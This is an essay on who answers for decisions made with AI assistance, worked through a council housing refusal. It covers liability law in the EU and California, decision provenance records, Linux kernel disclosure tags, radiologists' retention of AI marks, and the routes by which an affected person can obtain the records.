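The European Union has tried to correct that imbalance for some injuries. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable even if nobody proves it was careless. Three of the directive's provisions would help the patient with the damaged hearing.

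First, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it holds, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. Second, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the provider has to rebut the presumption.

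Under the third provision, which deals directly with sign-off, a maker's liability does not shrink because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The provider therefore can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the doctor's failure to check, although it can seek a contribution from the hospital afterwards. The provider could still argue that the doctor's decision was the only cause of the damage.

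The directive would do little for most people who receive an AI-assisted refusal. It compensates death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't count by themselves, so a rejected job applicant gets nothing. If the father lived in an EU country and his child's asthma got worse in the damp flat, the child might have a claim, but the family would have to show that the summary led to the refusal and that staying in the damp bedroom as a result made the asthma worse.

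In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts in fault-based claims presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and what an AI system produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would probably have helped little with sign-off, because its recitals excluded damage that followed from a human assessment where the AI system had only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to establish than without AI. The Anthropic trial suggests that this was mistaken. The last act was always human, but the analysts' own explanations would not have revealed how often a hidden coin flip had determined it.

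California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out a different excuse. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone can't argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", so neither a hospital nor a provider can blame the machine. But if a doctor signed off, the provider can still argue that the doctor made the decision, because AB 316 expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

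### Whether clearer explanations blur responsibility

One response to all this is to involve people earlier and more often. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that doing so has an unavoidable legal cost. They sort arrangements by how the person's input enters the computation:

| Arrangement | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the process finish or stop it | Accept or reject a single route from a navigation system |
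| Endpoint action | Make one real choice at the end, which becomes the output | Pick one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | Answer many questions that change what the machine does next | Settle the timing, the stops and the type of road with the system, step by step |

They favour involved interaction because each question shows something about what the machine is doing, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. But the longer the exchange, the harder it is to say which human or machine step led to the failure. When the person makes only a single choice at the end, they argue, that person's contribution is clear. An arrangement that explains the result better therefore makes it harder to attribute legal responsibility.

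The first half of this argument is persuasive. After an analyst and an agent have exchanged messages for an hour, nobody could tell from the transcript alone which message settled the result. The second half is mistaken because finding the last human act doesn't establish its effect. The housing officer's single click is easy to find, but it doesn't show whether she changed anything. Responsibility is therefore easy to assign when the chain is short, but it may well be assigned wrongly.

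The trade-off also seems avoidable. In the Anthropic trial, which involved long exchanges, randomising the agent's advice showed how strongly each of four intermediate choices depended on it. The difficulty remains for a single disputed case, but courts seldom need to find the step with the greatest impact. They ask who breached a duty, and a more detailed record can make that easier to answer.

When nobody can identify the cause, Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from asbestos litigation. Workers who had been exposed to asbestos by several employers and developed mesothelioma, a cancer, could not prove whose fibres caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each negligent employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover full compensation from any one liable employer.

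Proportional liability would suit some AI-assisted decisions. Suppose each of a group of claimants was refused something, and there is a 27% chance that the tool caused any given refusal. Under the ordinary standard of proof, none of them gets anything, even though the tool changed more than a quarter of the decisions. A proportional rule would give each of them 27% of their loss. The organisation would then pay about the right total, but the people the tool harmed would get too little, and others would be paid for harm it didn't cause. The analogy with asbestos cases is also imperfect, because every asbestos employer had already breached its duty, whereas a tool can influence a decision without any breach if its advice was sound.

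Chiodo and colleagues are more convincing when they warn against making the reviewer a scapegoat, but they overstate their main example. They write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way after the Tempe crash. Uber was not prosecuted, but it settled financially with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within weeks. Civil claims tend to reach the organisation because it has the money, while criminal law and professional discipline more easily hold only the individual responsible.

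### Liability whatever the decision's origin

A simpler approach would make the organisation answer for its decisions however much a person or a tool contributed. Some financial regulators lean this way. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

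Since 2016, each senior manager at a British bank has had a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, a regulator can penalise the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank properly supervised its supplier. He had not built the system, and the regulator didn't have to show that he caused each failure.

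For the council, this would mean naming a director responsible for the housing tool. A refusal that overlooked the damp would count against the council whether the officer, the summary or the screen was at fault, so the council would gain nothing from a signature given without real review. The director would have a personal reason to test the summaries and reduce the caseload of forty a day and, unlike the officer, would have the power to change both.

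But someone still has to show that the decision was wrong. A rule that ignores where a refusal came from doesn't settle whether treated asthma in a damp flat warrants priority, and it gives the father no claim for damages where housing law denies him one. A bad outcome also doesn't always show that a manager failed. Most such regimes excuse a manager who took reasonable steps, but an organisation can produce evidence of this as mechanically as an officer can sign forty letters. The named director would then become a moral crumple zone in the officer's place.

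It also doesn't decide how deployers and providers should share the cost. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to those who deploy their systems. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are worse placed to spot risks. If the law holds only the council liable, the provider has less reason to fix the summariser for its other customers. The council could try to recover its costs under its contract, but it would have to prove that the summary led to the refusal, rather than its own screen settings or the officer's workload.

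## Designing a record that shows where a decision came from

The father's claims depend on evidence that the council's ordinary file doesn't contain. The file holds his 64 pages, the outcome and the officer's user name. To show where the refusal came from, a decision record would have to answer six questions:

1. What material did the AI system receive?
2. What did it leave out of the material it gave the reviewer?
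3. What did it recommend and draft?
4. What did the reviewer think before she saw its advice?
5. What did she then read and change?
6. Who chose the system and its settings?

Automatic logs, which the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems, can help with most of these. But no log can capture what the officer thought beforehand unless the software prompts her to record it.

### Decision provenance

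Provenance is the documented chain of sources, systems and people that something came from. Scientists record the provenance of data so that others can reproduce their results. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed doing the same for decisions by recording the inputs that led to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects. The record would include choices people made while designing the system. They argue that research on accountability has concentrated on how algorithms work inside and neglected how data moves between systems and organisations. The housing case supports their argument, because comparing the file with the summary shows that the damp was left out, without examining the model, as long as the council kept both documents.

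Singh and colleagues describe two ways to capture this information. With disclosed capture, programmers write code to record particular events, so the record is focused but misses whatever they didn't anticipate. With observed capture, the underlying platform records everything that passes through it, which misses less but produces a huge amount of data. Disclosed capture in the council's casework software might record that the officer clicked "refuse", but only observed capture would also show that she had first pasted the file into a different chatbot. Neither method captures what staff intend or think, so somebody has to enter that by hand.

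*Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021), a later account of the same idea, includes system configurations and the state of the workflow in what is worth recording. In the father's case, that record would show that the screen offered two outcomes when the policy allowed three.

A standard format for such records has existed since 2013, when the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes any history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a letter or even an idea. An activity uses entities and generates new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened. In these terms, part of the refusal's history would read:

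- The summarising activity used the case file and generated the summary.
- The officer's review used the summary, the score and the draft, and generated the letter.
- The letter derives from the draft.
- The officer acted on behalf of the council.

An auditor can follow these links from the letter back to the file, and the council and its provider can combine their records because both use the same format.

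The third link needs more evidence than the others. PROV-DM gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint while making the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, the officer may open the health visitor's letter without it affecting her decision. The standard deliberately doesn't specify how to establish that one thing derives from another, so a correctly formatted PROV record can still contain a false link. PROV-DM also counts software, even a grammar checker, as an agent, so an auditor shouldn't treat "agent" as a finding about moral or legal responsibility.

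### Four levels of record

The record that takes the least effort is a note that the office used AI. A fuller one keeps the AI's drafts and marks what the reviewer changed. A full interaction log adds what she opened, in what order and for how long. The record that takes the most effort also includes the reviewer's own view, recorded before she saw the AI's advice. In the table, each level is assumed to include the ones above it.

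| Record | Empty approval | Framed judgment | Adopted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that the office used AI | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Drafts kept, with changes marked | Suspected, if she changed almost nothing | Visible, if the council kept the summary and someone compares it with the file | Visible only if she kept the tool's wording |
| Full interaction log | Visible from the times and unopened documents | Visible, including any options the screen left out | Possible, since the log shows that she saw the argument first |
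| Reviewer's view recorded before the advice | No clearer, since she can enter a view without reading | Clearer, if she formed her first view from the full file | Visible as a change of mind |

A note that records only that AI was used could mean that it corrected a comma or that it drafted a refusal. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) recommends describing the role the AI played, because editing language affects a decision very differently from recommending one. For the housing tool, that would take one more line: "summarised the file, scored the application, recommended refusal and drafted the letter".

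Marking changes is more useful when the software does it field by field. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) is a research review that used AI to help draft its data, which consisted of 68 records holding 884 values in total. Checking changed 31 of the records, but nobody logged which values changed. The researchers could therefore only place the error rate between 3.5% (one wrong value in each changed record) and about 46% (every value in those records wrong).

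A full log can show that an approval was empty, because nobody can review a file in eight seconds without opening it. It is less able to show that an officer took her reason from the tool. It would record that she read the tool's argument at 10:21 and signed at 10:27, but not whether she had already thought of that argument herself.

If reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's advice, the record shows much of where a decision came from. It also protects careful reviewers, since an officer who wrote "refuse" before the advice appeared can show that she didn't simply follow the tool. People seldom leave this evidence unprompted, as the Anthropic trial showed. The record is meant to measure the AI's influence, so it matters little that forming a view first didn't improve the physicians' accuracy in the heart-sound trial.

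If the officer takes two minutes to write down her first view in each of forty cases a day, she spends 80 minutes on it. She also has to read the full file first, because the summary would shape any view she based on it, and this gives up most of the time the summary saves. A council could ask for first views in a random tenth of cases. That would show how its officers generally respond to the tool, but the sample would probably not include the father's case.

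### The same argument in different words

Software can compare the final letter with the AI's draft and highlight the matching phrases. This works when the officer pastes in the draft and signs it, but not when the officer rewords the AI's argument. Suppose the tool writes, "Damp is a matter for the repairs team, and moving the family would only pass the flat to another household." The officer is persuaded and writes, "The mould needs fixing where it is. If these people leave, the next tenants will have the same trouble." The two passages share only the words "the" and "is", so a text comparison would attribute the whole argument to the officer.

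Matching can also exaggerate the AI's influence. An officer who had decided to refuse before she saw the draft might keep every word of it to save time. Software that compares meanings instead of words would catch the restated argument, but it couldn't show whether she had thought of the argument first. This matters because most of the Anthropic analysts repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

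Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, therefore examine the conversation instead of the finished text. Their starting example is a student who types every word of an essay although the AI proposed its thesis. Their system, CoTrace, breaks a task into goals and then into requirements, each small enough to check separately. A goal might be a day in Manhattan, and a requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. A language model reads the transcript, identifies who introduced each requirement, and judges whether earlier messages from the other party led to it. CoTrace then adds up these influences:

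$$M(p,\rho,r)=\sum_{a\in A_p}\mathbf{1}[\text{role}(a)=\rho]\;I(a\to r)$$

Here $A_p$ is everything participant $p$ did, $\rho$ is a role such as shaping the goal or carrying it out, and $I(a\to r)$ is the judged influence of action $a$ on requirement $r$. The student who typed the whole essay would get little credit for its thesis.

Kim and colleagues applied this to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI systems produced nearly all the output but did only 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping. Their share was larger for small decisions. In a comparison of three kinds of task, chatbots introduced 33% of the individual requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. Much of their influence was indirect, as when a user saw a draft and asked for something it had brought to mind.

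How people give instructions also seems to affect how much the AI contributes. In simulations where AI models played both parts, vague instructions from the "user" raised the share of requirements that came from the assistant from 31% to 70%. The number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the result. An officer who types "deal with this application" may therefore hand over more of the decision than one who asks the tool to list the medical evidence, without getting a better answer.

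Ten people also used CoTrace to review their own travel-planning chats. They then rated their contribution to carrying out the task 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale, and nine said they had noticed something new. One said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The group was small, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores participants saw may have anchored their new ratings.

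Counting contributions doesn't measure their effect, which is the main problem for an auditor. If the officer supplies nine considerations and the tool supplies a tenth that reverses the result, the tool's share is 10%. CoTrace's influence score is also a model's judgment that one message plausibly led to another. Unlike the flip rate, it doesn't compare what people do under different advice. The method is best used to find the few exchanges in a long transcript that an auditor should read closely.

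Even with a good trace, someone still has to evaluate the work. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used CoTrace to review two students' work with an AI. They noticed broadly similar patterns, but one gave one of the students a mark of 0, while the other kept that student's original mark of 100. Ye's argument explains why this can happen. A trace can show where a judgment came from, but not whether the person understands it and is prepared to defend it, or how much help the rules should allow.

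### The refusal as a complete record

The example below uses invented details to show how the most demanding level might look in the version of the father's case where the officer reads everything and then adopts the tool's reason.

| Field | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Material given to the tool | All 64 pages, stored as they stood that morning | Software |
| Material used | Summary: 21 pages, but not page 47. Draft letter: 9 pages, including page 47 | Tool's source links |
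| Summary | One page, including "younger child has asthma, takes medication" | Tool |
| Score and advice | 46 points when he needs 50. Refuse | Tool |
| Settings | Tool version 4.2. Threshold of 50, the provider's default, which the purchasing manager accepted on 3 March. Screen offers two of three outcomes | Software and purchasing manager |
| Officer's first view | 10:20. "Priority. Damp in the bedroom is making the asthma worse, p. 47" | Officer |
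| Documents opened | Full file from 10:02, with two minutes on page 47. Summary, score and draft at 10:21. Nothing else | Software |
| Draft letter | Argues that damp is for the repairs team and that a move would pass the flat to another family | Tool |
| Changes | 10:25. Officer corrects the surname and rewrites the passage about damp | Software |
| Decision | 10:27. Refused. "Changed my view because repairs can deal with the damp" | Officer |
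| Sign-off | Officer's name, on behalf of the council | Officer |

The last column matters because a neat form can make everything in it look equally reliable. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for research reviews that use AI, similarly distinguishes between fields that the AI filled in, fields that a person entered, and fields that someone checked against the source. The council should also record which entries someone has checked against the source, because an officer can accept the tool's entry without confirming it.

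An empty field is better than a default that nobody has confirmed. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* reports a check of 372 fields in another batch of records, which found 19 errors, all in the provenance field. The software had entered "mixed" by default, when the right answer was "human" in 15 cases and "AI-generated" in 4. If the council's form began with "officer reviewed full file" already ticked, it would produce the same kind of error, and the record would overstate how much the officer had reviewed.

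The entry for material used should include pages that the tool read and did not rely on. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, shows how misleading a list of supporting sources can be. Suppose a tool looks for a condition that 20% of cases have. Each document mentions it 90% of the time when it is present and 20% of the time when it isn't. If two of $n$ documents mention it, the log-odds that it is present are

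$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}+2\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+(n-2)\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}$$

The probability is about 39% with three documents and about 0.1% with six. A record that cites only the two supporting documents would look the same in both cases.

The formula assumes that the documents are independent and that a document's failure to mention something is evidence against it. It would be badly wrong about the damp, because most of the father's papers have no reason to mention his child's bedroom. The omission is therefore no evidence against a health visitor who described it. An auditor needs to know which documents the tool read and which of them could have mentioned the point.

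### How an auditor reads it

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) developed a useful method while auditing code that X, the social media company, had published for its recommendation system. They started from what the user sees and traced each part back to whatever produced it, which they call a backwards walk. When they reached a model, list or setting that X had not released, they recorded a dead-end. They found 13 dead-ends, mostly in the parts of the system that filter and rank posts.

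An auditor can treat the father's letter the same way. The passage about damp is in the officer's words, so a text comparison would attribute it to her. But she first wrote that she would grant priority, and the log shows that she opened only the tool's output between writing that and changing her mind. The draft most likely persuaded her.

The Anthropic trial shows that a recorded change of mind can be much stronger evidence of the AI's influence than agreement alone. The switching rate was 60% when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed, so at least (0.60 − 0.06) / 0.60, or 90%, of the switches after a disagreement would not have happened if the agent had agreed. That figure comes from only 38 cases in a different kind of work, so it doesn't give the odds for this officer.

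Next, the auditor traces the score of 46 points. The summary omitted page 47, so the auditor adds the damp described there and runs the scoring step again. If the score rises above 50, the omission explains the recommendation, but not the officer's decision, because she had read page 47 herself. The auditor then traces the threshold. The record identifies the purchasing manager who accepted the default of 50, but doesn't include the provider's reason for choosing that number. The auditor can't trace the threshold any further unless the provider explains it.

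Bekavac and Mayer sort components into four groups by what an outsider can inspect: (1) both the logic and the values, (2) the logic but not the live values, (3) only the call to an outside service, or (4) only a name. The threshold belongs in the first group if the record preserves its value. The provider's model is probably in the third, since the council can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other.

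They also check whether the live system still uses the code they are reading. X's release contained 36 references to settings in old code that the current system never reached. Without this check, they would have mistaken those references for dead ends. The council's written policy could similarly mislead an auditor, who therefore needs the configuration that ran on the day of the decision.

By the end, the auditor has good evidence that the officer conducted a real review, that the tool probably turned a grant into a refusal, and that nobody at the council deliberately chose the threshold. The refusal depends on the repairs team fixing the damp, so the auditor also looks outside the record for a repair order. If there isn't one, the officer accepted an argument based mainly on a repair nobody had ordered, and the father has a much stronger complaint than that an AI wrote his letter.

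### Police reports in California

Some American police forces already use AI to draft reports. The best-known product is Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) explains that such software turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft, which the officer must review and finalise.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the draft it generated. Once an officer had copied the text into the police report and closed the window, nobody could compare the two. If a report described a man as "shouting threats" and the recording contained no threat, the officer could blame the software, and a defence lawyer could not check whether the phrase came from the software or the officer.

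California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, requires this kind of record for officers' reports written with AI. According to the California Legislature's analysis of *SB 524*, the report must identify the type of AI program used and include the signature of the officer who prepared it. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. AGORA's *California SB 524*, a summary in a database of AI laws, adds that an audit trail must identify who used the AI and any footage involved. Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement.

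This is the second level of record, with part of the third. It lets a lawyer compare the AI's draft with the signed report and see whether the officer changed anything. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), as introduced, would also have required a record of who made changes, and the amended text of March 2025 would have required every draft to be kept. The final law requires only the first draft to be kept.

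That limit could matter if an officer generates three drafts and uses the third, because the first may not be the one that shaped the report. California's *Penal Code section 13663* defines a first draft as a document "produced solely by artificial intelligence". If an officer types an outline and the software expands it, the agency might argue that no first draft exists.

The law also doesn't require officers to record their own account before they see the draft. This matters more for police than for the housing office, because the officer is a witness. After reading a fluent draft, an officer may find it hard to separate what it describes from what they remember. The officer could dictate a few sentences at the scene, and the software could store them as a baseline before showing the draft.

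### Two lines in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, uses a different design, with one line to record responsibility and another to record the AI's involvement. Contributors have long ended each change with a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to submit the code. The project adopted a policy for AI tools on 10 February 2026 as part of its documentation for version 7.0, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*.

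The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line. The human who submits the code must review it and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and the model version. This is a good way to keep approval from hiding the AI's influence, because the signature shows who is responsible for the code without implying that the same person wrote it.

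The second line did not last. In July, Brauner (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. Jeff Layton, another developer, wanted to remove it altogether, since not everyone complied and it wasn't clear why the project was collecting the information. Pinchart (2026) replied that another kernel document still asked contributors to disclose tools that generate code. In an exchange that Stoakes (2026) quotes, Jori Koolstra argued that reviewers need to know what the AI did, not merely that it was used, and Vlastimil Babka answered that the project couldn't enforce the tag anyway.

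By October, about 10% of the 18,533 changes in a forthcoming version carried the tag, as Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement and others deliberately ignored it. A missing tag was therefore nearly useless as evidence. If half of all changes had involved AI, then (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 44%, of the untagged ones would have done so too. (The true share is unknown.)

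The current Linux kernel documentation no longer includes the Assisted-by line, but it keeps the rule that only a human can sign. Maintainers still want contributors to explain how they used AI. According to LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post that quotes a report on the discussion, they agreed that the explanation belongs in the cover letter, which introduces a set of changes, and not in the permanent change history. LPAR objects that if serious defects appear later, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them.

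Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, thinks what matters is whether developers understand their code, whichever tools they use. That is a reasonable test for accepting a change, but it is less helpful to someone investigating a pattern of defects two years later, who may need to find every change a particular model wrote. The original tag would have supported that search if people had used it, but the shortened one could not have.

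The kernel's experience doesn't show that a council's record would fail, because a council runs its tool on its own system and can log every summary and draft without asking the officer. Kernel contributors write code on their own computers, so the project has to rely on what they disclose. The council would still depend on honest disclosure when an officer uses a chatbot on her own phone. Layton's third objection also applies to the council, because a field that nobody uses is hard to defend. For each field, the council should be able to say which audit or appeal would need it.

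The tag also covered only AI's role in writing the code. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the kernel project now runs several AI models on each proposed change to help review it, and uses AI to write and edit the messages that explain changes. A complete record would have to show AI involvement in the review and the explanation too.

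### Flags on every machine-written field

Marking AI-written text on the reviewer's screen, and not only in the archive, might help her while she can still change the decision. Wu, of the software company Atlassian, describes a system in use that does this, flagging every machine-written field and linking it to its sources. Each time the system reads a source, it returns a proposed answer, a reason, a link to the source and a rating of how reliable the reading is. Because models are poor judges of their own confidence, the rating depends on things anyone can check, such as whether the source is long enough and whether the reason is grounded in it.

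Wu evaluates how accurately the system reads and combines evidence, but has not studied whether the flags affect people's decisions. A laboratory study described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that flags could help. The 28 software developers in the study were poor at recognising AI-generated code by themselves, but when the researchers told them that a piece of code was AI-generated, they searched and verified more, and repaired it better.

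Constant flags may work less well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that people may stop noticing a label that appears on almost everything, and that they can come to rely on a badge instead of testing. The housing officer would see flags on the summary, the score and the letter in each of her forty daily cases. A flag on "takes medication" would show her that the tool wrote the phrase, but not that page 47 contains something worse. A list of the medical documents the summary did not use would probably help her more.

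A council could test this by seeding errors in test cases, showing the flags in a random half of the cases, and comparing how many errors officers catch in each half. With 100 seeded errors in each half, the test would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 50%. It would probably not detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but even that rise might be worth having, since the flags take almost no work to add once the software records who wrote each field.

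## Getting records kept, disclosed and believed

The council's casework system could store most of this automatically, but the council may not want it to, because a record that helps an auditor trace the refusal also helps the father challenge it. Hospitals faced this problem decades ago, when radiologists began using software that marks suspicious areas on a scan and had to decide whether to save the marks.

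### Why hospitals delete the AI's marks

An experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025 shows what radiologists have to fear from a record. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and his colleagues had more than 1,300 members of the public act as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors learned about AI:

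| What the jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| An AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| An AI also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| An AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. Bernstein calls the extra blame for missing what the AI found an "AI penalty".

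This gives a hospital a reason to delete the AI's output. Suppose that jurors never hear about the AI if the hospital deletes its marks, so that 56% side with the patient. If the hospital keeps them, the figure is 75% when the AI caught the bleed and 50% when it didn't. Let $s$ be the share of the radiologists' missed bleeds that the AI catches. Keeping the marks makes things worse for the hospital when

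$$0.75s + 0.50(1-s) > 0.56 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s > 0.24$$

So once the AI catches more than about a quarter of what its radiologists miss, the hospital does better in these lawsuits if it deletes the marks, and its incentive to delete them grows as the AI improves. The one-quarter threshold is rough, because the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be chance. If keeping the marks never helps the hospital, deleting them is safer however rarely the AI is right.

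Many radiologists seem to have reasoned this way long before the experiment. *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* (Ridley, 2015) reports a 2013 survey of 47 people who read mammograms with detection software. 72% rarely or never archived the software's marks, and 81% worried that archived results could lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. Watts, an imaging manager who wrote the retention guideline for a 19-hospital system, chose to delete the marks, reasoning that if the hospitals stored them all, a cancer would eventually appear where the software had once placed a mark, and a sound reading would look like malpractice.

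That fear is reasonable, because software that marks many harmless spots will mark some future cancers by luck. But deleting the marks also removes the evidence when the radiologist was careless. It can hurt a careful radiologist too. AuntMinnie's *CAD printouts raise legal issues* mentions an Ohio practice that used its saved records to successfully defend a lawsuit.

Deletion also risks a finding of spoliation, which means destroying evidence one had a duty to keep. A court may then tell jurors to assume the evidence was unfavourable. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who writes about law, argued that the marks resemble an informal chat with a colleague and so aren't part of the medical record. Eliot Siegel and Jonathan Mezrich, who ran the survey, replied that radiologists bill for using the software and don't bill for chats. Siegel and Mezrich have the better argument, and it also applies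 to the housing tool, because a council that pays for summaries so that officers can rely on them can't easily dismiss one as informal chat.

Keeping a record can also change the decision. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with fake AI results that were wrong on 12 of them. For the eight healthy patients whom the fake AI flagged, the radiologists wrongly ordered a follow-up scan 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result, and 86.0% when they believed the hospital would keep it.

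The difference between deleting and keeping is small, though Watts treats it as striking. The analysis included only five radiologists, so each figure rests on 40 readings, and 5.5 points is about two of them. When the AI wrongly cleared patients with cancer, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI's wrong advice did far more damage than the prospect of a record. Still, reviewers have a reason to agree with the AI if they expect a lawyer to see any disagreement.

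Recording what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's result is a better remedy than deletion. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI caught. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the team's earlier experiment used the same hypothetical case, so the second reading appears to remove most of the AI penalty. Participants may simply have given the radiologist credit for looking twice. Either way, a record of both readings seems to protect the reviewer, and it also shows the AI's influence best.

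Hospitals could also record the AI's measured error rates with its output, since jurors who knew them were more lenient. A note that the tool is wrong in one case in ten would be useful evidence in favour of a housing officer who overrides it.

### When admitting AI use costs credit

Individual workers have their own reasons to hide their use of AI. Ye discusses a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise and translate but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might see this as lazy or as a sign of weak editorial standards. Ye argues that it is reasonable for workers to conceal AI use when disclosure would hurt their professional standing, and that they may use private tools instead of logged ones. A strict logging rule could therefore make the record look cleaner while pushing officers to use AI on their own phones.

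Ye is mainly concerned with what he calls unowned judgment, an AI-shaped judgment that no person or institution is prepared to answer for. His example is a peer reviewer who submits an AI's objections to a paper without being able to defend them. Detecting AI use doesn't show whether the reviewer can defend the objections. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to identify reviewers who seemed to have broken its ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. But this method could have flagged a reviewer who had checked and agreed with every objection as well as one who had read nothing.

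Ye proposes three remedies, and the housing case shows how much each would help. The first is to describe the AI's role, which works only if people notice that role. Most analysts in the Anthropic trial left the agent out of their explanations, so the software should fill in this description wherever it can.

Ownership checkpoints are the decisions for which someone must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse it, answer a challenge and correct mistakes. They take little work because they don't require a log of every prompt. A supervisor could pick three of an officer's refusals each month and ask her to explain them with the tool's output hidden. An officer who had signed after eight seconds would struggle. One who had read only the summary might explain the case fluently, so the supervisor would have to read the full file first. An officer who had adopted the tool's reason would pass,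 and on Ye's account she should, because owning a judgment doesn't require having thought of it first. Checkpoints therefore test whether someone can answer for a refusal, but they can't replace a record of where it came from. Reducing the checkpoint to a box marked "I understand and endorse this decision" would only add another signature.

The last remedy is protected disclosure, which lets staff report AI use without an automatic penalty and gives them a way to repair the work. Similarly, American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run scheme within ten days usually avoid the regulator's penalty, though the regulator can still find that they broke the rule. The council could promise not to discipline an officer who admits that she used her own chatbot. But it can't stop the father's lawyer from using the admission, or outsiders from imposing an AI penalty as the mock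 jurors did. The promise should also have limits, because an officer who pasted a child's medical records into a public chatbot may have caused a data breach that the council must report.

### Who can demand the record

A complete record is of little use to the father if he can't get it. These are the main routes in England:

| Route | Who can use it | What it can reach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
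| Disclosure in a lawsuit | The parties | Relevant documents the other side holds | Privilege, and cost out of proportion to the case |
| Subject access request | The father | His own personal data | Other people's data, and some legal exemptions |
| Freedom of information request | Anyone | Information a public body holds, such as its tests of the tool | Cost, commercial interests, personal data |
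| Regulator's demand | The ICO | Records it needs to check data protection | The ICO has to decide to investigate |
| Contract audit | The council and its auditors | The provider's logs and tests | Whatever the contract allows |

The father should start with the subject access request, because the summary, the score and the draft letter all contain his personal data. The council must normally answer within a month. It might black out a neighbour's name, but it would have little reason to withhold the summary of the father's file.

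A freedom of information request suits questions about the tool, such as how often officers override it. A council can refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours of staff time, so poor records can block a request even when no one is trying to hide anything. If staff had to spend five minutes checking each file for an override, 18 hours would cover only 216 files. If overrides were recorded in a searchable field, the council could answer in minutes.

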